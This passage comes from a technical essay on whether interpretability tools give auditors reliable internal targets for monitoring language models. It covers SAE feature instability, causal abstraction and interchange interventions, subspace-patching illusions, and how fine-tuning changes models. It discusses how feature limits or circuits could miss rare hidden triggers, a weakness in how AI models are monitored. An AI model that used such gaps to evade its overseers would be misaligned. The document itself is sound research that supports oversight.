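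Suppose a rewriting rotates the residual stream, so that h becomes Rh. We can adjust the SAE by replacing E with ERᵀ, D with RD and c with Rc. Since ERᵀRh = Eh, the feature activations z don't change. The reconstruction becomes Rĥ, and its error ‖Rh − Rĥ‖ equals the old error ‖h − ĥ‖. Every SAE therefore has a rotated counterpart with the same loss, so rotating the best dictionary for the old activations gives the best dictionary for the new ones. Feature directions are equivariant and feature activations are invariant, so SAE features of the residual stream pass the rewriting test.

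This argument applies to an SAE carried over to the rewritten model. Training a new SAE on the rotated activations can give a different dictionary, because the random starting weights don't rotate with the residual stream and Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes. In a ReLU layer, the training objective changes too. If a rewriting multiplies a unit's activations by 10, the squared error on that unit counts 100 times as much.

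### Two dictionaries for one plane

Even when the model stays the same, changing the SAE's random seed can change the features it learns, because several dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well. For example, suppose the activations lie in a plane and point in every direction equally often, as they might for a cyclical concept such as the time of day. A dictionary with features at 0°, 120° and 240° then fits them as well as one with features at 60°, 180° and 300°.

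| Activation | Active features in A | Active features in B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), at 0° | 0°: 1 | 60°: 1, 300°: 1 |
| (0.87, 0.5), at 30° | 0°: 1.15, 120°: 0.58 | 60°: 1.15, 300°: 0.58 |
| (0.5, 0.87), at 60° | 0°: 1, 120°: 1 | 60°: 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, with at most two active features and the same average L1 penalty. They therefore score the same on the objective, and a training run may end at either one or at any rotation of them. Although both dictionaries span the same plane, the most similar features in A and B have a cosine of only 0.5.

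Sparser data could make A the better dictionary. If activations occurred only at 0°, 120° and 240°, A would need one active feature and B would need two, so a TopK SAE with k = 1 would learn A. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a more general theorem. If two dictionaries both rebuild a rich enough set of examples exactly, using at most k active features per example, they are identical up to the order and scale of their features. The theorem requires that no two different combinations of k features produce the same vector, which means that any 2k directions in the dictionary must be linearly independent. Three directions in a plane are never linearly independent, so the theorem doesn't cover our example. For 16,384 features with k = 64, the theorem also uses a set of more than 10³⁶⁰ examples, although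 fewer might be enough.

### New seeds, new sizes, new data

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares TopK SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. It pairs the features of two SAEs one to one, first by encoder weights and then by decoder directions, and counts a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

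Some of these unshared features have clear meanings. One responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a second SAE has nothing similar. So a single SAE misses features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the SAE's loss. Differences could also arise because solutions tie exactly for the best loss, as in the plane example, and better optimisation would not remove such ties.

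The features an SAE finds also depend on its dictionary size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be split further. They trained ReLU SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had matches above 0.7. But 657 features in the 1,536-feature SAE had no match in the 768-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

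The larger dictionaries had a different problem because their features could be partly split into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature SAE. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four components per feature. The components of the Albert Einstein feature included scientists, famous people and Germany. Leask and colleagues explain this with a toy case of three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe all nine coloured shapes with two active at a time, but nine features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features in a large dictionary.

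*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the idea that there is a true set of features. It assumes that every activation is a combination of at most K "atomic" features. Under further conditions, it proves that no other dictionary can describe the activations with fewer active features, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. The blue-square dictionary uses one active feature where the original uses two, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires every combination of K features to occur, with strengths that vary freely. In the toy case, nothing is both red and blue, and a blue square is always equally blue and equally square. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how freely concepts combine in real text.

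Their theory predicts that a larger SAE keeps the features of a smaller one and adds to them. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and came back at larger ones. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. The features were more reproducible than Leask and colleagues' results would suggest, but embedding models produce one summary vector for a whole text, so their features may behave differently from those in a language model's residual stream.

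Good reconstruction does not guarantee the same features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. For a variant of TopK on Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million activations preserved the model's predictions almost as well as one trained on the full set, but only 2.2% of its features met Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million activations, 28.9% did. Even these figures may overstate reproducibility, because the SAEs seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs shown as examples, the feature has the same index in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were different.

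### Plausible explanations from random networks

Researchers often judge a feature by how well they can explain it. A language model reads passages where the feature is active and writes a description, and a model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this method on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and scored 100 features from each SAE.

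In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it occurred. This suggests that random networks score well because they still give each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "trainers" and a language model can describe it accurately. In later layers, however, features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while most features in random networks responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. Their result shows that an accurate description of a feature is evidence about the text it responds to, but only weak evidence that the model learned to compute it.

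### How often does a feature come back?

Comparing two SAEs gives a yes or no for each feature. To measure how reproducible each feature is, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features and k = 64, and all saw the same billion activations in the same order. The *reappearance probability* of a feature is the probability that an SAE with a new seed contains a feature whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original. For a feature i in one of the SAEs, the estimate is

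pᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95.

The mean was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if pᵢ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

They then deleted random features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. In one test they deleted stable features, and in another they deleted four times as many unstable ones. This more than made up for unstable features firing less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable features. Deleting stable features still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable features also tend to track spelling. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of their automatic explanations and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" occurs in 4% of explanations for unstable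 features and 32% for stable ones.

An auditor can't conclude from this evidence that unstable features are harmless. Average effects can hide a rare trigger, and Barez and colleagues report that rare and context-specific features vary most between seeds.

Measuring feature stability across seeds detects the failure Heap and colleagues found. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the automatic explanations could still score highly, but few features recurred across seeds.

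Feature stability depends heavily on the sparsity setting. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three sparsity settings, with 8,192 features per SAE. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both other SAEs.

| Active features per token (k) | Stable features | Features that never fired |
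|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 0.17% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 69.3% |

Dead features explain only part of the collapse at k = 256, since just 16% of the remaining features were stable.

Lim and colleagues also looked for signs of stability that an auditor could measure in a single SAE. They found that features with many close neighbours were more stable. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves room for other arrangements. Crowding alone predicted stability with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.61 for how often a feature fires. Six such measurements together scored 0.87.

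Features in a crowded region could still match by accident. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so four features at right angles in a plane would always match a rotated copy of themselves. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched features fire together. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next-closest direction. So the stable features seem to be the same, at least in what they respond to.

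### When a subspace recurs and its features do not

Unstable features could be noise or different ways of dividing up the same subspace. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features and measured how much of another SAE's unstable features those directions capture. They captured nearly as much as the other SAE's own main directions did. So the unstable features of both SAEs span nearly the same subspace, even though the individual features rarely recur.

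A synthetic experiment shows that ties of this sort are enough to produce the pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained on these activations found the other 80 in almost every run. The features they learned in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, even though the SAEs recovered the plane itself much better than chance.

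This suggests defining an internal target as a condition on the subspace instead of on one feature. Let V be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The part of h inside the subspace has length ‖Vᵀh‖. In the two-dictionary example, this length is 1 for all three activations in the table, whether an auditor computes the plane from A or B. A limit on the 0° feature in A, by contrast, has no single counterpart in B. The length also stays the same if a rotation R is applied to the stream, because h becomes Rh and V becomes RV.

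The length shows how strongly the subspace is active, but not which of its concepts is active. If 0° stood for a harmful request and 180° for a harmless one, a limit on the length would treat them the same. An auditor could add a probe that works only inside the plane and has just two weights and a constant to fit.

A more serious obstacle is that the unstable features in GPT-2 span far more than a plane. Their *effective rank*, which counts directions according to how much the features use them, is 59% to 65% of the stream's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. For stable features it is about 80%. Even a random subspace of 480 dimensions would contain 62% of a vector's squared length on average, so a limit on the whole region would restrict most of what passes through the layer. A useful target needs a small group of related features whose shared subspace recurs, and so far Gerasimov and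 colleagues have demonstrated that only in their synthetic data. They also caution that ties may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

### Making dictionaries more stable

Reproducibility depends heavily on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2. The JumpReLU SAE in the last row learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

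| SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The most stable type of SAE also gives the worst reconstruction. Training a TopK SAE for longer reduces the share of unstable features at first, but that share levels off at about 8% after 10 billion activations, as expected if some of the instability comes from ties.

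Song and colleagues are more optimistic about TopK, and want consistency between runs to become a standard criterion for SAEs. On synthetic data, where they could give the SAE the correct number of features and the correct k, TopK recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for ReLU. On language-model activations, where nobody knows the correct values, their TopK SAEs reached an average cosine of 0.80 between runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is the share of features that matched. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, the average cosine was 0.79 and 64% of features were stable.

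Another option is to penalise the SAE's own weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small L2 penalty to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among features that were still alive, the share that met the strict criterion across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty killed roughly 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the SAE they examined most closely. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Steering with a feature had the expected effect in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%. That comparison excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE because they had no valid explanation. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%.

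Gerasimov and colleagues also tried replacing the squared error with one that divides by the variance of the activations in each direction. In its pure form, this error doesn't change under any invertible linear change of coordinates, so it would remove the problem with rescaled ReLU units. The replacement they tried made features more stable but reconstruction considerably worse.

Their most successful method combines several SAEs. They pooled the features, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. However, the method requires training several SAEs first, and it favours common features over the rare ones an auditor may be looking for.

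### Does stability show that a feature is real?

The random-network control is the best evidence that stability reflects something the model has learned. But a feature can be stable without being a basic unit of the model. Leask and colleagues' SAEs agreed on 94% of their features at a fixed size, but their larger dictionaries still contained composites such as the Einstein feature. The SAEs in such a comparison share an objective, so they can share its bias toward merged concepts. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues also trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order, which probably makes the features more alike. Peng and colleagues' comparison across different kinds of text is a harder test, and a feature that passes it is less likely to be an accident of one dataset.

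Instability does not show that a feature is an artifact. SAEs failed to reliably recover the 20 features in Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic plane, even though those features were real by construction.

An auditor monitoring a single model can avoid the problem by publishing one trained SAE and using it unchanged, or converting it by the rules above if somebody rewrites the model. A limit on one feature in that SAE is then as well defined as a limit on a probe's score. Both limits also need evidence that the model uses what the feature or probe detects, which Lim and colleagues did not collect for their matched features.

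## Can the algorithm be identified when coordinates cannot?

Many researchers try to find out what a model uses by describing the algorithm it runs instead of its directions. Suppose a developer claims that a chatbot first judges whether a request is harmful and then uses that judgement to decide whether to refuse. This claim doesn't refer to specific neurons or directions, so it could hold for a model and all its rewritten copies. An auditor can test it by replacing the judgement from a harmless request with the one from a harmful request. If the claim is right, the chatbot should then refuse the harmless request.

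### Swapping a variable between two runs

This kind of replacement is called an *interchange intervention*. The auditor runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then repeats the base run with one internal variable set to its value from the source run. The birth-year swaps by Emneby and colleagues were interchange interventions.

For example, an algorithm can add three numbers a, b and c by computing S = a + b and then S + c. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7). If S comes from the source and c from the base, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. The table compares this prediction with the outputs of two small networks that each sum their two hidden units.

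| | Base run | Source run | Base run after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | S = 3, output 6 | S = 9, output 16 | S = 9, output 12 |
| Network with hidden units a + b and c | (3, 3), output 6 | (9, 7), output 16 | (9, 3), output 12 |
| Network with hidden units a and b + c | (1, 5), output 6 | (4, 12), output 16 | (4, 5), output 9, or (1, 12), output 13 |

Both networks add correctly, but only the first responds to a swap as the algorithm predicts. No change of coordinates would make the second network do so, because its hidden units are (1, 5) for both (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2), although S is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second.

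*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. A rewriting doesn't change IIA as long as the auditor also converts the variable's location. For example, if a rewriting multiplies the first hidden unit by 10, swapping that unit still produces 12.

In real networks, a variable rarely has a neuron to itself, so researchers use a *translation map*. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines this as an invertible function for each layer that turns the activations into new coordinates, with a separate group of coordinates for each variable. To swap a variable, the auditor translates the activations, replaces that variable's coordinates, translates back and lets the network finish its run. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if every permitted intervention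 on its variables has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a popular method, distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a map, usually a rotation, whose swaps produce the predicted outputs.

### How any network can match any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation, or even a linear map. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the translation map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. They consider only swaps of values that the network produces on real inputs, and they make five assumptions:

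- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could form a numbered list, as finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable one of its own and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly when nobody intervenes.

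The second assumption excludes the network with hidden units a and b + c. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights satisfy this assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

The proof uses the fact that a single real number can encode an entire input. Suppose a network adds three whole numbers and satisfies the assumptions. We can choose a translation map whose new coordinates each encode the whole input. Every coordinate then encodes (1, 2, 3) in the base run and (4, 5, 7) in the source run. After a swap, one coordinate encodes (4, 5, 7) while the others still encode (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we can translate it back into any activation vector that isn't already in use. The algorithm's answer for the mixture is 12, so we choose an activation vector from which the network outputs 12. Infinitely many are available, because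 ordinary runs use only countably many.

We could do the same for an algorithm that computes b + c first, or one that starts by checking whether a is even. The network supplies only a way to produce each output, and the translation map supplies the rest of the algorithm. Wentworth's proposal for coordinate-free interpretability has a similar limit, because few properties stay the same under every reversible change of coordinates.

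### Random networks with perfect scores

Nobody could compute the map in the proof, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether trainable maps have the same problem. They used Pythia language models and a task called *indirect object identification*. A typical prompt is "Anna and Tom met at the café. Tom gave the book to", and the right answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name.

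With a reversible neural network as the translation map, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models can't perform the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption. The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every step, including step 0.

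Sutter and colleagues also tested small networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to decide whether (x1 = x2 and x3 = x4) or (x3 = x4 and x5 = x6) is true. One algorithm computes the two "and" statements and joins them with "or". The other checks whether x3 = x4, checks whether at least one of the other two pairs is equal, and joins the results with "and". The researchers trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to store the second's. With linear maps, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly, but matched the other with an IIA of only about 0.75 or 0.65. With non-linear maps, this difference almost disappeared.

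In a related task, every kind of trained map failed for an algorithm that begins by copying the first input, with accuracy near 50%. The non-linear map could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but not to 1.28 million. So a map can exist in theory but be too complex to learn.

### What should limit the map?

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A high IIA is almost no evidence about the network if any translation map is allowed. If the map must be linear, IIA is informative only for variables that the network stores linearly. They cite evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle. A low score with a linear map could therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the map is too simple.

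One response is to accept linear maps anyway. The known rewritings of a transformer all change the activations linearly, so a linear map for the original model has a linear counterpart for each rewritten copy. The rewriting test therefore gives no reason to allow non-linear maps. An argument for them has to be based on how networks store information rather than on the demand for coordinate freedom.

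Rotations are not always enough, however. Suppose two variables in a ReLU layer lie along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). If a rewriting multiplies the second unit by 10, the directions become (1, 10) and (1, −10), which have a cosine of −0.98. No rotation can put them on separate axes, although an invertible linear map can. DAS with rotations suits the residual stream, but inside a ReLU layer its score could depend on the units' scale.

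During training of the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy, as we would expect if the maps measured something real. Sutter and colleagues find this interpretation intuitively appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. The IIA of the linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so these maps too may have solved part of the task themselves.

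Another response is to penalise complex maps. Map size is informative, since maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed, while the eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout. But a penalty requires a rule for trading accuracy against complexity, and researchers who faced the same trade-off with probes never agreed on one. The measured complexity can also depend on the coordinates. A reversible network splits its input coordinates into two halves and updates each half using the other, so rotating the activations could change how large a network the auditor needs.

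A third option is to test the map on new inputs. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, the test sentences were new but the names were not. When they used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the random model but remained perfect on the trained one. A linear map also scored reasonably well on the trained model. This is their clearest separation between a trained and a random network, and an auditor can easily run the same check.

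Testing the map on new inputs only partly solves the problem. It can detect a map that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned to compute the algorithm's variables itself from whatever information the layer contains. In the experiment with known algorithms, the test inputs were freshly drawn random vectors, and the non-linear map still matched the wrong algorithm.

Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, constrained the network instead of the map. They trained small transformers to classify points using labelled examples in the prompt. Reordering the coordinates of all the points doesn't change the right answer, and renaming the classes only renames the answer. Before each attention step, they randomly shuffled the coordinates and the class labels, and they undid the shuffle afterwards. A network's weights can adapt to a fixed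 shuffle but not to one that changes on every run, so training had to produce weights that work under any shuffle. These weights had a simple, regular pattern.

Lutz and colleagues extracted an explicit algorithm from this pattern. Each layer measures how similar the examples are in their features and labels, uses these similarities to compute weighted averages, and adds a multiple of the averages to every example's features and label. After averaging over five training runs, the constrained transformers' predictions agreed closely with those of ordinary ones (R² above 0.98). However, the constrained transformers are separate models, so similar predictions and responses to changed inputs don't establish that an ordinary transformer runs the same algorithm. The networks also had only one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers or normalization.

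### Many explanations for one small network

Even with simple maps, a network can match more than one algorithm. Suppose a network has hidden units a, b and c and outputs their sum. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0) replaces a + b and gives 12 in the earlier example, which matches the algorithm that adds a and b first. Swapping the component along (0, 1, 1) replaces b + c and gives 1 + 12 = 13, which matches the algorithm that adds b and c first. Both algorithms have perfect IIA under a rotation, although the network adds all three numbers at once.

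In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such alternatives exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute the function after everything else has been deleted, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fits its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, or 45,543 in total. For the second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where the algorithms' variables could be. They found 159 placements with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

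Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

The counts probably overstate the problem for realistic tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so at most 16 base-source pairs can test a variable. Networks that computed several logic functions at once had fewer explanations per function, although the decline stopped at about four functions. Some explanations also differ only in location, for instance because two neurons carry the same information.

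Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three units each. It is unclear how the count would change for a language model. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an explanation that proposes a different algorithm.

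A developer who only wants to predict or control a network on inputs like those already tested can use any of the matching explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An auditor has more reason to worry, because two explanations that agree on every tested swap can disagree about an untested input.

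### The dispute over subspace patching

DAS replaces only the component of an activation vector along one direction, which is a form of *subspace patching*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that subspace patching can create a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input x, with hidden units (x, 0, x) and outgoing weights (0, 2, 1). Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first is disconnected from the output and the second, though connected, is always zero.

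Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0) instead also gives 5, because the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which then affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

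Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which person comes first, once in a feed-forward layer and once in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later computation. For the feed-forward layer, this is the part that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part that has no effect on three important attention heads. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the average preference fell to zero.

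| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the feed-forward direction's effect depended on a part that can't influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole layer did not reproduce that effect. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. Like the perfect scores on random Pythia models, this suggests that the search can create a variable instead of finding one, and in this case the map was linear.

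Geiger and other developers of DAS object to the word "illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in the copying network, the same check rejects the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues consider the right answer. Without its disconnected part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that gives 1.8 instead of 5.

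That result depends on the convention of not rescaling the shortened direction to unit length. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it would make the loss of effect larger, but the arithmetic shows that it restores the full effect.

| Direction | Output after the swap | Without the disconnected part | The same, scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| "Illusory" direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

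The check does not single out the third unit under either convention. Only one direction affects the copying network's output, so both candidates reduce to the same line once the disconnected part is removed. The feed-forward layer in GPT-2 has 768 dimensions that affect its output, which gives the check many more ways to distinguish good directions from bad ones. The copying network is therefore a poor guide to how the check performs on GPT-2.

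Makelov and colleagues point out that, after a suitable rotation of the copying network's hidden layer, the "illusory" direction takes over the role of the third unit. Since the layer has no nonlinear function, this rotation is a legitimate rewriting, so the difference between the two directions depends only on the choice of basis. In GPT-2, the corresponding rotation would have to mix a feed-forward layer's activations with the residual stream, which the architecture doesn't allow. The distinction can therefore survive the rewriting test in GPT-2, even though it fails in the copying network, where it was introduced.

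Wu and colleagues also question the GPT-2 evidence. The swap changes 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which looks to them like a failure to find any structure. They add that the model's preference for the correct name can fall by half without changing its answer, for instance if that name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a consistent 50% shift from one of them is significant.

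The two groups' measurements agree despite this dispute. Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the swap, and confirming the result with other experiments. Nothing in the reply contradicts that advice.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

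An auditor who applies one standard to several models may only need to know whether a new model works like an approved one. Sun and Toneva (2026) call this similarity *interpretive equivalence* in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* and try to detect it without describing the algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

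Their procedure makes variants of each model by altering components that don't contribute to the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. In repeated trials, it checks whether a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model. If p and q are the shares of trials in which this is true for the first and second models, the score, called *congruity*, is

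1 − |p + q − 1|.

If the models use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, so p = q = 0.5 and the score is 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. A score of 1 doesn't always show that the algorithms are the same, because p = 1 and q = 0 also give 1. This could happen if one model's variants were all nearly identical and the other's were widely scattered.

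Sun and Toneva first tested the procedure on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms as transformers, four that sort the list and two that use counting to detect duplicates. They then generated 100 implementations of each, with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Implementations of the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects broad similarities between algorithms.

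Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect object task, using ten variants per model and 200 sentences. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters matched one with 160 million, which suggests that researchers could study the small model to learn about the large one. Some pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

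The families also differ in training data and architecture, and either difference could make their activations less similar even if the algorithms were the same. A more convincing test would compare models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same algorithm. The handmade transformers partly provide such a test, since their architectures varied, but their task is far simpler than anything an auditor would check.

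The procedure also relies on linear similarity, which makes it insensitive to rotations and rescaling, as the rewriting test requires. But two networks could store the same variables in ways that no linear map connects, and the procedure would then treat one algorithm as two. As with Gram matrices, neurons that don't affect the output can also lower the similarity. A more flexible comparison would not easily solve this because, according to Sutter and colleagues' results, a powerful enough map would make the activations of almost any two networks match.

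Finally, someone must know which components don't matter before the procedure can make its variants. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva took this information from earlier circuit studies, so the method still requires someone to find the circuit, even though they don't have to name the algorithm. The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, and a neuron outside one of them may belong to another. The choice of circuit therefore affects which variants the procedure makes, and possibly the score. A circuit also describes the model only on the prompts used to find it, so the procedure could miss a component that responds to a hidden trigger.

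## Does an internal target survive further training?

Developers usually modify a trained model by fine-tuning it for new tasks, compressing it to save memory or building successors from it, and they often don't refit the original's probes and feature dictionaries. Singh's rotated transformers showed that even two copies that compute the same function can diverge under identical training with Adam. If the copies differ in scale, this happens with plain gradient descent too.

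### Equal functions can learn differently

Suppose a model multiplies its input x by two weights, so that its output is abx. It computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 4 and b = 1/4. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. The derivative with respect to a is then gb, and the derivative with respect to b is ga. After one step of gradient descent with step size η, the product is

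(a − ηgb)(b − ηga) = ab − ηg(a² + b²) + η²g²ab.

For a small step, the last term is negligible, so the product changes by 2ηg in the first copy and by 16.06ηg in the second, about eight times as much. If ηg is 0.01, the product falls from 1 to 0.98 in the first copy and to 0.84 in the second. Adam reduces the difference. Its first step moves every weight by η, so the product changes by about 2η in the first copy and 4.25η in the second.

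Kim used the same dependence on scale to produce any ranking of attention heads by gradient, but here it changes what the model will do after further training. An auditor who has checked one copy knows how the other behaves today, but not how it will behave after the same fine-tuning. A requirement about future training must therefore specify the stored weights and the optimizer as well as the function.

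Reordering the residual stream's coordinates and flipping their signs doesn't cause this problem if the developer also converts Adam's running averages. Sweeney derives algebraically that the average gradient changes its order and signs, while the average squared gradient changes only its order, because squaring removes the signs. Sweeney did not resume a training run to confirm this.

### What a fine-tuned model inherits

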